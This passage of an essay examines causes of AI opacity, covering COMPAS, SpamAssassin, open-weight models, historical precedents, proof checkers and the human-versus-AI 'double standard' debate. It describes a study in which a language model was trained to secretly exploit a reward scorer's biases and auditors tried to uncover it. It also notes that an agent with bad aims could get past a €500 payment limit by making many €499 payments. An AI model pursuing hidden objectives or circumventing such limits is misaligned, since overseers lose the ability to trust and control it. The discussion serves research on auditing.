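A readable model can also improve decisions. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Some judges may not know this and may give seriousness too little weight because they assume the score already covers it. Long questionnaires are also prone to mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, and about 23% will contain an error in the 26 questions behind the violence score.

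Rudin proposes that, for certain important decisions, the law should forbid black boxes when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers to report how well readable models perform on the same task. That would be easier to enforce, but sellers would have little reason to work hard on the readable models. Rudin complains that researchers often tune simple methods badly when comparing them with their own methods.

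The main limit of the argument is that it relies on tabular data, in which each column already means something, such as age or number of convictions. People have done much of the interpretation before the model receives the data. In an image, each input is only the brightness of a pixel, and Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage with images. She does describe image networks that are easier to follow. One identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. A user can see which comparisons decided the answer, but the layers that determine what counts as similar remain hard to interpret.

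Rudin's argument is a good reason to doubt a bank that says it needs an inscrutable model to score loans. It helps little with chatbots, because she does not discuss language models, which have no readable substitute.

### SpamAssassin, a filter that most users cannot read

SpamAssassin is an open-source spam filter that runs on mail servers. It consists mainly of rules, each of which checks a message for one feature and adds or subtracts points. By default, the filter marks a message as spam if the total reaches five. Unlike the word weights in Burrell's spam filter, the rules have names and short descriptions. Several look for letters from supposed Nigerian officials, which her filter did not represent as a distinct kind of spam.

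SpamAssassin can also list the rules a message triggered. Suppose a chess club's newsletter gets 2.4 points for coming from a server on a blocklist of suspected spammers, 1.7 for a subject line in capitals and 1.2 for being mostly one large picture (the points are invented). The total is 5.3, so the newsletter goes into the junk folder. A programmer can see that an ordinary subject line would lower the total to 3.6. The club's secretary has the same list in the message's technical headers, but may not know that the headers exist or what a blocklist is.

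The secretary lacks the expertise to understand the filter. Nobody has hidden anything, and the filter is simple enough for an expert to understand. A half-hour explanation from someone who runs a mail server would make up most of the gap.

Even SpamAssassin is not a pure case. Its developers have used a program to set many of the points from samples of sorted mail, so they may be unable to say why a rule is worth 1.7 points rather than 1.5. Other organisations run the blocklists and may not explain why they listed a server. People can also read a rule without knowing what it will do. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a benefits system that rejects anyone unemployed for more than six months. The rule is clear, but whoever wrote it may not have realised that it could exclude women on maternity leave.

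### Language models that anyone can download

A developer that releases a language model's weights lets anyone run the model and examine or change any number in it. This removes much of the secrecy but seldom all of it, as the low transparency scores of DeepSeek and Alibaba show. A better test case is OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit. The institute has published the weights, the training data and code, and copies of the models saved at different stages of training.

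An expert with all this material can answer questions that outsiders can't answer about a closed model, such as whether a particular sentence was in the training data. But no one can read the weights and explain in general why the model prefers one answer to another. The developers of closed models, such as Anthropic, can't do this for their own models either, even though nothing is withheld from them.

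The remaining obstacle is inherent complexity. Disclosure is still useful, because researchers need the weights for most methods of studying a model's internal workings.

### Complexity as an excuse for secrecy

When a system is both secret and learned from data, outsiders may be unable to tell which cause of opacity matters more. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality estimates from BreezoMeter. Rudin recounts that BreezoMeter's machine-learning model rated the air as good while other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. Without access to the model, nobody outside the company could find out whether the error came from a faulty sensor, a simple programming mistake or something that no engineer could have traced.

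Owners can use this uncertainty as an excuse for withholding. A bank may say that disclosing its model is pointless because nobody could understand it. That would make disclosure insufficient, but it would not justify withholding anything. Experts might understand more than the bank expects, and Cofone and Strandburg point out that owners can disclose a good deal about even an inscrutable model.

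The excuse of complexity also fits badly with the argument that secrecy prevents cheating, because applicants will struggle to learn how to cheat a model that nobody can understand. Secrecy can still protect the bank from competitors, since a rival could copy the weights and use them without understanding them. A bank can therefore consistently argue that its model is both inscrutable and commercially valuable, but then it is withholding the model to protect a trade secret rather than because the model is complex.

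Secrecy can also encourage complexity. Rudin notes that rivals can easily work out a very simple formula, so an owner who wants to protect one has a reason to make it more complicated. Suppose a secret score is based on 26 yes-or-no questions, and a yes to each adds a fixed number of points for that question. Someone who can submit invented answers and see the exact score needs only 27 attempts to recover the formula: one with every answer set to no, and one for each question with only that answer changed to yes. If the effect of each answer can depend on all the others, they might have to try all 67 million combinations. The more complicated formula would be better protected, but also harder for the owner's own staff to understand.

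### Secrecy that keeps experts out

Outside experts often find errors and simpler explanations that the owner has missed or doesn't want to find. Secrecy makes their work slower and less reliable. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from public records. For each age, they examined the lowest-scoring defendants, many of whom had just been arrested for the first time. The other parts of the formula should add as little as possible to these defendants' scores, so the scores should mostly reflect age. According to the company's guide, the lowest scores should have fallen along a straight line, but they followed a curve. The company replied that the guide was an informal description.

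ProPublica had concluded that COMPAS gave black defendants higher scores than white defendants with the same age, sex and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues argue that this conclusion does not follow, because ProPublica made a wrong assumption about how the score depends on age. They cannot prove their own account either, because only the company can check it. Publishing the formula could have settled the question. ProPublica's separate finding that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often does not depend on the formula.

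Language models are much harder to investigate, so access may matter even more. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of getting high ratings from the automated scorer used in training. They first gave the model invented documents about the scorer's supposed biases, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

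Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data discovered it. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read the answers, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, asked the model questions designed to expose odd behaviour and used tools that extract recognisable concepts from its internal activity.

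The experiment shows that experts with full access can uncover a hidden objective that is not obvious from a model's ordinary answers. It is much weaker evidence that query access is inadequate, because only one team had to rely on it. Even if access made no difference and exactly three of the four teams were going to succeed, there would be a one in four chance that the team with query access was the one to fail. That team may also have been less skilled. The other teams received both the weights and the training data, so the comparison cannot show which of the two they needed.

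The training data may have made the task unusually easy because they included documents describing the biases. An objective that arose by accident would leave no such documents, but a developer who had deliberately given a model a secret loyalty would have good reason to give auditors only query access. Testing more teams, randomly assigned to receive the weights, the data, both or neither, would give a clearer answer.

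| Case | Cause present | What would remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, for a defendant | Deliberate withholding | Publishing the weights and scoring rules | Some arithmetic, which an expert could explain |
| SpamAssassin, for an ordinary user | Lack of expertise | Training, or help from someone who can read the rules | The reasons for exact point values and blocklist entries |
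| OLMo, for an expert | Inherent complexity | Better methods of analysis, or a simpler model if one could do the job | With the methods of 2026, most of the opacity |
| A secret loan model that its owner calls too complex to explain | Deliberate withholding, and possibly inherent complexity | Disclosure, then a readable model if it is equally accurate | Whatever experts with full access still cannot follow |
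| The model with a hidden objective, for the team with query access | Deliberate withholding and inherent complexity | Access to the weights and training data, plus expert analysis | How the model's weights produce most of its behaviour |

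## Which of the three is new with deep learning

None of Burrell's three causes began with deep learning. Rulers kept secrets and laypeople struggled to follow experts long before computers existed, and by the 1960s some programs were already so complex that nobody fully understood them. But "new" has several senses. A form of opacity is new in kind if nothing earlier had its defining feature, and greater in degree if that feature has become more common or more severe. It can also be old but have a new role, because more now depends on it. Forged signatures, for example, are ancient, but they threatened people's savings only once banks accepted cheques.

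A difference of degree can become a difference of kind. Müller, writing about very large datasets, notes that a big enough increase can call for a new name, as when a baby becomes an adult, or push a system into a different state, as when extra weight makes a bridge collapse. One sign that opacity has changed in kind is that a remedy stops working. Ten auditors can review ten times as much code as one, so a longer program only needs more auditors. If no number of auditors could understand a program by reading it, its opacity is different in kind.

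### Secrecy and lack of expertise before computers

Burrell observed that large organisations have always had internal procedures that could fairly be called algorithms and that the people subject to them did not fully understand. The sociologist Max Weber wrote about official secrecy a century ago. Müller likewise says that shallow opacity, in which an institution could explain a decision but doesn't, can arise wherever institutions use data to make decisions, with or without AI.

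Software has made withholding more common, because one secret formula can now score millions of people. The bigger change is that companies can hide a model's existence as well as how it works. A bank that hides its formula still tells applicants that it has refused them, so they know there is a decision to ask about. In their own research, AI companies now rely on unreleased models, such as the Claude models that METR studied in 2026. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists or what it can do.

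Hidden capabilities also predate deep learning. Mathematicians working for the British government invented public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments, in the early 1970s, and the government kept their work secret until 1997. But a company can use a hidden AI model to help build the next one, so the gap between what insiders and outsiders know may widen without outsiders being able to measure it. This is still deliberate withholding, and disclosure is still the remedy.

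Lack of expertise is just as old. English courts kept their written records in Latin until 1733, so most litigants needed someone else to explain them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1972) warned of a similar divide in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*. He worried that if computational thinking became dominant but remained confined to certain social classes, those classes and everyone else would lose the ability to communicate with each other.

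It is hard to say whether this form of opacity is growing or shrinking. Language models can explain code to people who can't read it, but AI also writes code faster than engineers can review it. This is fairly new for engineers, who used to be the experts everyone else relied on, though they mostly lack time rather than expertise.

### Earlier systems that nobody could follow

Inherent complexity is more plausibly new, but Burrell's examples show that it does not require deep learning. Her spam filter is a linear model, and her digit reader is a network with one hidden layer, which is not enough to count as deep. Researchers were already building similar networks in the 1980s.

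The mathematician Norbert Wiener described much of the problem even earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but warned that this might take years or generations, by which time their criticism would come too late to matter. His main example was a checkers program that used the record of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces gained or lost. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such methods leave designers without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

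A machine that doesn't learn can also do more computation than its makers can follow. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People may know how Deep Blue works but not why it made a particular move. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, which would take a person checking one position a second more than 1,100 years.

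Weizenbaum was concerned with programs that had grown too large and too old. Teams of programmers spent years building systems to choose bombing targets in Vietnam or run war games in the Pentagon, and most of them had moved on by the time the systems came into use. No single person or small team could then understand how the systems worked. As a result, Weizenbaum wrote, people made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody dared to change the rules substantially because almost any such change might stop the whole system from working. He returned to the subject in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

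The second consequence applies less to learned models. Developers can retrain a neural network on new data without understanding the old version, so it may be easier to change than one of Weizenbaum's programs. But they may not be able to predict everything else the retraining will change.

Size alone did not make these programs incomprehensible. Weizenbaum contrasted them with Dendral, a program with more knowledge of chemistry than many chemists with doctorates. Dendral rested on an explicit theory, so unless there was a programming error, anyone who disputed its answer had to dispute the theory. Weizenbaum's student Ronni Rosenberg developed the idea in a master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), which also argued that incomprehensibility depends on who uses a system and for what, and so is not a property of the system itself. An airline's reservation system could be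 clear to the clerks who used it every day but baffling to the analysts who had to modify it. Nearly 30 years later, Humphreys treated opacity as relative to a person in much the same way.

The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had claimed that nearly all the philosophical problems raised by computer simulations were already familiar from other fields. Humphreys replied that opacity was one of the things that made simulations new, because people had to rely on calculations they could not follow. In a weather simulation, though, scientists know what every number stands for, such as the air pressure over a particular square of sea. The only reason they cannot follow the calculation is that it has too many steps.

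Mathematicians faced a similar difficulty in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the whole argument, so accepting it meant trusting a machine. But mathematicians could still understand what the computer did in each case and why the cases were sufficient.

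Neural networks raised a different problem, which researchers complained about well before deep learning became dominant. In the mid-1990s, Rich Caruana and other researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real in the records because doctors sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well, but sending them home because of it would have been dangerous. The researchers could delete that rule from the readable model, but they could not tell what similar rules the neural network had learned, so they decided not to use the network on patients.

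| Earlier case | Who or what set the rules | Did each part have a known meaning? | Why people could not follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers program, 1950s | People chose the factors, and training set their weights | Yes | Its play depended on how many weights combined |
| Military programs, 1960s and 1970s | Many programmers | Once, but people forgot | The programmers had left |
| Weather simulation | Scientists | Yes | Too many steps |
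| Four-colour proof, 1976 | Mathematicians | Yes | Too many cases |
| Pneumonia network, 1990s | Training | Not in the hidden layer | The hidden units did not match familiar concepts |

The last row describes the same kind of opacity that today's models have. If that kind was ever new, it was when researchers began training networks with hidden layers.

### Rules that no person wrote

One possible novelty is that no person writes a learned model's decision rule, since nobody chooses the individual weights of a neural network. By contrast, people wrote every line of the Pentagon systems that Weizenbaum complained had, in effect, no authors.

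Statisticians have used data to set the weights in their formulas since the early nineteenth century, when Legendre and Gauss published the method of least squares. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did so too, but Samuel denied that this gave it any independence from him. In a reply to Wiener, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he argued that a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified.

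Samuel was right that he had specified how the program should learn, but he could have done so without knowing what the method would produce. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, rejected the belief that computers can do only what they are programmed to do. Weizenbaum similarly wrote, in a book passage reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), that there are many ways to "tell" a computer something. A programmer who gives a computer a million examples and a method for learning from them has told it what to do in a much weaker sense than one who writes out each rule.

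Samuel chose the factors in his checkers program and understood them, and training set only how much each one counted. In a neural network with hidden layers, training also produces the factors, so reading a list of them no longer tells anyone what the program takes into account. This was a change in kind, but it happened before deep learning, which has enormously increased the number of learned factors.

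### Makers who are in the dark

Even the developers of a large language model cannot fully explain it. Müller considers this kind of opacity specific to machine learning. The systems Weizenbaum described are a counterexample, because their makers could not understand them as a whole. One could answer that people had once understood each part of those systems and that better records might have preserved this knowledge, whereas nobody ever had such knowledge of a learned model.

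It is new for software developers not to know why their product works, but people in other fields, including medicine, have often made things that worked for reasons they did not know. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane and his colleagues explained its main mechanism in 1971. Regulators require trials, which can show that a drug is reasonably safe and effective even if nobody knows why.

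Trials work well for drugs because each drug has a few approved uses and patients' bodies are fairly similar. A hospital could test a pneumonia model the same way. A model that people can use for almost anything is much harder to test in a trial.

### One system for many tasks

The range of tasks a single model can do may be a better candidate for what is new. The same language model can translate a contract, diagnose a fault in a boiler and write a program. Computers have always been general-purpose machines, but an ordinary computer runs a different program for each task. If a bank uses one program for payroll and another for loans, an auditor can examine the loan program and ignore the payroll program. A language model uses the same weights for both jobs, and nobody can separate out the part that deals with loans.

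Generality is also more recent than deep learning. Vold and Harris wrote in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021) that AI systems were still limited to particular domains, although deep networks had dominated machine learning for nearly a decade.

Generality weakens testing, the remedy that works for aspirin, because a developer cannot test every use of a general model. It does not make any single answer more opaque, since a network that only reads digits is already hard to understand. But if the standard for calling something new in kind is whether a remedy stops working, generality is the strongest case, and it arrived with large language models rather than with deep learning as such.

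### Systems that act on their own

The last possibility comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps without asking a person to approve each one. Machines that act without supervision are not new. Weizenbaum counted clocks as autonomous machines, and a landmine needs no further instructions once buried.

Autonomy is also distinct from opacity. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Abiri quotes, separates the challenge of autonomy, which raises questions about the central place of humans as legal actors, from that of opacity, which limits people's ability to understand and evaluate what happened. Some autonomous devices, such as landmines, are not opaque, and a secret credit score is opaque even though it takes no action of its own. Vold and Harris regard the problem of controlling a very capable AI as a risk new to AI, whereas arms races and new weapons have parallels in other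 technologies. But the premises of their argument are about the system's power and goals, not its opacity, and people might be unable to stop a powerful system even if they understood it completely.

Opacity still matters more when a system acts because, as Wiener argued, the people in charge of a fast machine may be able to turn it off but not know until too late that they should. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs.

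An applicant who cannot understand a bank's refusal can appeal, and the bank can reverse its decision. If an AI agent sends money, deletes files or contacts strangers, a later explanation may not undo the damage. Inherent complexity is not new, but it can now prevent people from stopping an action in time as well as from explaining a decision.

Each of these features has precedents, but their combination gives some support to the claim that current AI is unprecedented. Although every invention combines older things, these features also make one another's remedies less effective. Trials can make up for a lack of explanation unless a system has too many uses to test, and supervision can make up for incomplete trials unless the system acts faster than a supervisor can follow.

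### Proofs that people can check without understanding

Mathematics has a remedy that doesn't depend on trials or supervision. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language that a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, can read. The checker confirms that every step follows from earlier steps by one of a few permitted rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Someone who trusts the checker can be sure that the theorem is true without following the argument or knowing anything about who, or what, wrote it.

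Readers of the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem had to trust a program written for that one problem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier answered much of the objection to that proof by completing a version for a general proof checker, which other people had tested on many other proofs.

By 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs. Such a proof may be too long for anyone to master, but anyone with a suitable computer can run the checker.

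A proof can also be verified before most people understand it. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long it must take to solve certain logic problems, and the result came with a machine-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They could look for a clearer argument knowing that the result was true.

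Even with the checker, a person must confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. If a careless definition of "map" covered only maps with fewer than five regions, the checker would accept a very short proof of the four-colour theorem that was correct but worthless. Fortunately, the statement is often much shorter than the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is only that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

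### Why a proof checker cannot check a system's aims

A similar check that an AI system will pursue the aims its developers intended would be very useful. The first obstacle is writing down what to prove. Wiener imagined training a machine to fight a war by having it play war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match the country's actual aims, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He also described an automated bottle factory that would bankrupt its owner by producing far more bottles than anyone would buy. Proving that the factory's program maximised production would not help, because maximising production was the wrong goal.

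Rosenberg made a similar criticism of program verification, the use of proofs to show that software meets its specification. She argued that these proofs deal mainly with the program and don't make the larger system around it easier to understand. That system includes the people who chose the problem and the purpose they wanted the program to serve, so a program can meet its specification and still solve the wrong problem.

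The other obstacle is that a proof is a finished object, whereas an aim affects what a system does in situations nobody has yet described. Once a sound checker has accepted a proof, nothing that happens later can make it wrong, even if the system that wrote it wanted to deceive people. But a correct proof does not show what that system's aims are. Checking a million of its past actions would show that those actions were acceptable, but not what it would do next.

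People can rely on a system they don't understand when they can check each result independently. If a system factors a large number, for example, anyone can multiply the factors together to see if they are right. Advice on whether to accept a job offer can't be checked this way, because no quick calculation shows whether the advice was good or whose interests it served.

Proofs can still guarantee limits on what a system can do. A bank could put an AI agent behind a small program that blocks any payment above €500 unless an employee approves it, and then prove that the program always does so. The guarantee would hold whatever the agent's aims were, provided that all its payments went through the program. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, people will probably be able to obtain many more such guarantees. But the bank would have to think of each limit in advance, and an agent with bad aims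 could make a thousand harmful payments of €499 without breaking this one.

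## Human minds are opaque too: the double standard argument

Banks, courts and hospitals let people make important decisions even though nobody can prove what another person's aims are. A loan officer who refuses an applicant can usually give a reason, but nobody can look inside her brain to check whether it was the real one. Some philosophers conclude that it is inconsistent to demand more transparency from AI than from people.

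The best-known version of this argument comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets it out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI systems that make decisions are at least as transparent as people who make them.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
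3. Therefore, that concern is a mistake.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. But Hill states the argument more strongly than Zerilli and colleagues do. They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions and mainly object to the idea that it should describe a system's internal workings.

Zerilli and colleagues take their preferred kind of explanation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Explaining her behaviour through her beliefs and desires in this way is what Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. A description of her neurons would be far longer and wouldn't help anyone understand why she stayed in. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems can provide similar explanations. For example, an insurer's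 program could show a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

Proponents of the double standard argument criticise a British House of Lords committee that wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if it was somewhat less accurate. Human experts in those fields do not meet such a standard. Appeal courts, for example, seldom overturn a trial judge's view of which witnesses to believe, because the judge saw how the witnesses behaved. Yet the judge may be unable to say exactly what made one of them convincing.

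The double standard argument compares the inherent complexity of machines with that of brains and largely leaves secrecy aside. A loan officer who is hiding nothing may still not know what decided a case, and a neuroscientist could not tell her from a scan of her brain. If she knows her real reason and conceals it, that is deliberate withholding. So even if the argument succeeds, it gives equivant no reason to keep the COMPAS formula secret.

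### How well people know their own reasons

The main evidence for the first premise comes from experiments in which psychologists control something that affects people's choices and then ask them to explain those choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

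In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the average share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

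Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to assess a job applicant from her file. They varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women then reported how much each fact had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgements.

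For judgements of intelligence, the women's reports matched the actual effects with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For judgements of how much they liked the applicant, the women's correlation was -0.31, and the outsiders did about equally badly. This fits the theory, since most people have a good idea of what should affect a judgement of intelligence. But each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so the low figures are imprecise, and some individuals may have known their own reasons well even if the averages don't show it.

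Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other limits. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong about their reasons, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also did not claim that people could never be accurate. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who learn explicit rules for their judgements, could report at least roughly how much weight they gave each factor. A loan officer who follows a written policy might do the same.

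*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment by confusing the process of deciding with its causes. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that she compared how the stockings felt without knowing why the last pair seemed best. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it does not help a rejected loan applicant much. Even if the loan officer carefully compared the applicant's income and debts, the applicant needs to know if a dislike of his clothes also affected the decision.

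In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to study explanations more directly. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Two people saw through the trick because it was performed badly, and the researchers excluded them, which left 354 swaps. The other participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including the swaps they identified afterwards.

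Some people then gave reasons that could not have been their original ones. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a swap.

Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results when they secretly switched jams and teas. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

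These experiments show that a fluent, confident explanation is weak evidence that someone knows why they made a choice. They do not show that people's explanations of their real choices are false, because the researchers never established why anyone preferred a particular face. Some explanations of swapped choices contained traces of the real reason, as when a man holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. People may also have missed the swaps because of lapses in attention or memory rather than a lack of self-knowledge. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if asked to look for them. Choosing between photographs also has no consequences, whereas a loan officer may have to defend her decision to a manager.

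More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with a total of 1,144 people. In three, participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or kitchen quality. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each attribute had actually influenced them, and compared these estimates with the reports. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many people had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations fell only slightly when these people were excluded.

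Morris and colleagues also showed the choices to observers and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that the choosers had some insight into their own minds. But the choosers could see all nine attributes listed, and had no reason to be embarrassed about valuing an attribute such as the kitchen. The study did not test whether they would have noticed an influence like the position of the stockings. People may therefore be fairly good at reporting how they weighed the factors they knowingly considered, but poor at detecting other influences.

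Human explanations may also have an advantage that these experiments did not measure. Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people who give a reason often feel bound to act on it. A loan officer who tells an applicant that his debts were too high has some incentive to treat the next applicant's debts the same way. Even if her explanation was a guess about her past decision, it becomes a better guide to her future ones. The programs that explain a neural network's decisions usually work separately from the network, so their explanations do not change what it does next. A bank could add a check that compares new decisions with earlier explanations, but then the consistency would come from the bank's procedures. Peters does not conclude that people should avoid opaque AI, and argues in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that scientists can trust research that uses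 AI without full transparency.

The first premise is therefore true for some systems and doubtful for others. A readable scoring formula is more transparent than any loan officer. A large neural network with a separate program to explain it may be less transparent than an officer who follows a written policy and has to justify her decisions to colleagues. Language models can generate explanations of their answers, but these explanations, like people's, often leave out what influenced the answers.

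### Equal opacity and unequal danger

Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second. He argues that people tolerate opacity in one another because human minds are stable, similar and reasonably safe. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, and people have long experience of how others behave. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. Two decision-makers can therefore be equally opaque while one is much more likely to do something terrible for reasons nobody can see.

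Hill's most extreme example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others who consider AI a threat to human survival. An AI told to make paper clips might turn everything it could reach into paper clips. No human manager would interpret the instruction that way, although nobody can fully explain the manager's brain. If the AI could also give plausible reasons for each step, as people do, those reasons would make the danger worse by hiding it. Hill argues that showing that people are opaque too does not answer anyone who thinks AI is this dangerous, though he does not try to prove that it is.

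In response to concerns about biased algorithms, Zerilli and colleagues argue that people are biased too, often in ways that are harder to correct. Hill objects that AI may discriminate in new ways. For example, a lending model might use some combination of phone settings and shopping hours as a proxy for ethnicity. A regulator who knows how prejudiced loan officers behave would not think to look for that.

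Hill argues well against the second premise as he states it, but he does not show that greater transparency is the right remedy. If AI is more dangerous, people need more protection from it, but better testing, limits on what the system can do, or a decision not to use it could also provide that protection. Transparency deserves priority when tests are likely to miss the danger. The paper-clip example is such a case, because a system might behave well until it had the power to do otherwise.

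Hill also denies defending a double standard. He would apply the same rule to people, and would not entrust decisions to a new kind of human who changed as fast as AI and cared as little about others as an AI might. Zerilli and colleagues likewise want the standard to depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The two sides could therefore agree on a single rule requiring more transparency where the risk is greater. They would still disagree about how risky AI is, and experiments on human introspection cannot settle that question.

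### Design faults and missing reasons

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) describe two kinds of situation in which machines need a higher standard. In one, a system fails because of its design. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. The software that adjusted the angle of the plane's nose relied heavily on a single sensor, and it pushed the nose down when that sensor gave a false reading.

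In the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues prefer, the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This is accurate but too incomplete to show an engineer how to prevent another crash. She needs to know that one faulty sensor was enough to cause the disaster, so that she can make the software compare readings from several sensors.

Günther and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that people sometimes need this kind of explanation for human behaviour too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains it better than any supposed wish to insult people. But doctors often cannot trace behaviour to the brain's wiring, and they cannot easily change that wiring. Engineers can usually examine and change software, so they are more responsible for what it does. The argument is persuasive, but the aircraft's software was not a neural network, so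 the example is weaker evidence about systems that resist examination.

The other situation arises when a system has no reasons that people could recognise. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 inputs, each giving the colour of a pixel. One of the features it relies on might be

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ ÷ x₂³

where x₁ is the value of the first pixel, and so on. No ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this formula. Someone could truthfully say that the network would have detected a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but in the next picture that pixel might make no difference. The statement therefore does not help anyone predict what the network will do, as Mary's wish to save money helps her friends predict what she will do next weekend. A second program could offer a simpler, more familiar reason, but nobody could be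 sure that it matched the network's real one.

Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people must instead explain how such a network is built. That would not give an applicant a reason for the decision, so their example is a better argument against using such systems where people are owed a reason. The example may also apply to fewer systems than it seemed to in 2021, since researchers have found recognisable concepts inside large models, such as the features representing Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

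### Answers in defence of AI

Defenders of the double standard argument can reply that human minds are not very safe, since tyrants have started wars and ordered massacres. Zerilli and colleagues make a related point in reply to the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They answer that some officials can too, and that anyone with the authority to deploy an army should meet a higher standard of transparency than a person or machine with less power.

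Experience with tyranny has helped societies design safeguards such as courts and elections, as Hill could point out, but it does not tell voters which candidate will try to dismantle them. Human opacity is therefore dangerous when one person has a great deal of power, even if it is tolerable in a loan officer. Hill's contrast works best for people in ordinary jobs, whose colleagues can correct their mistakes.

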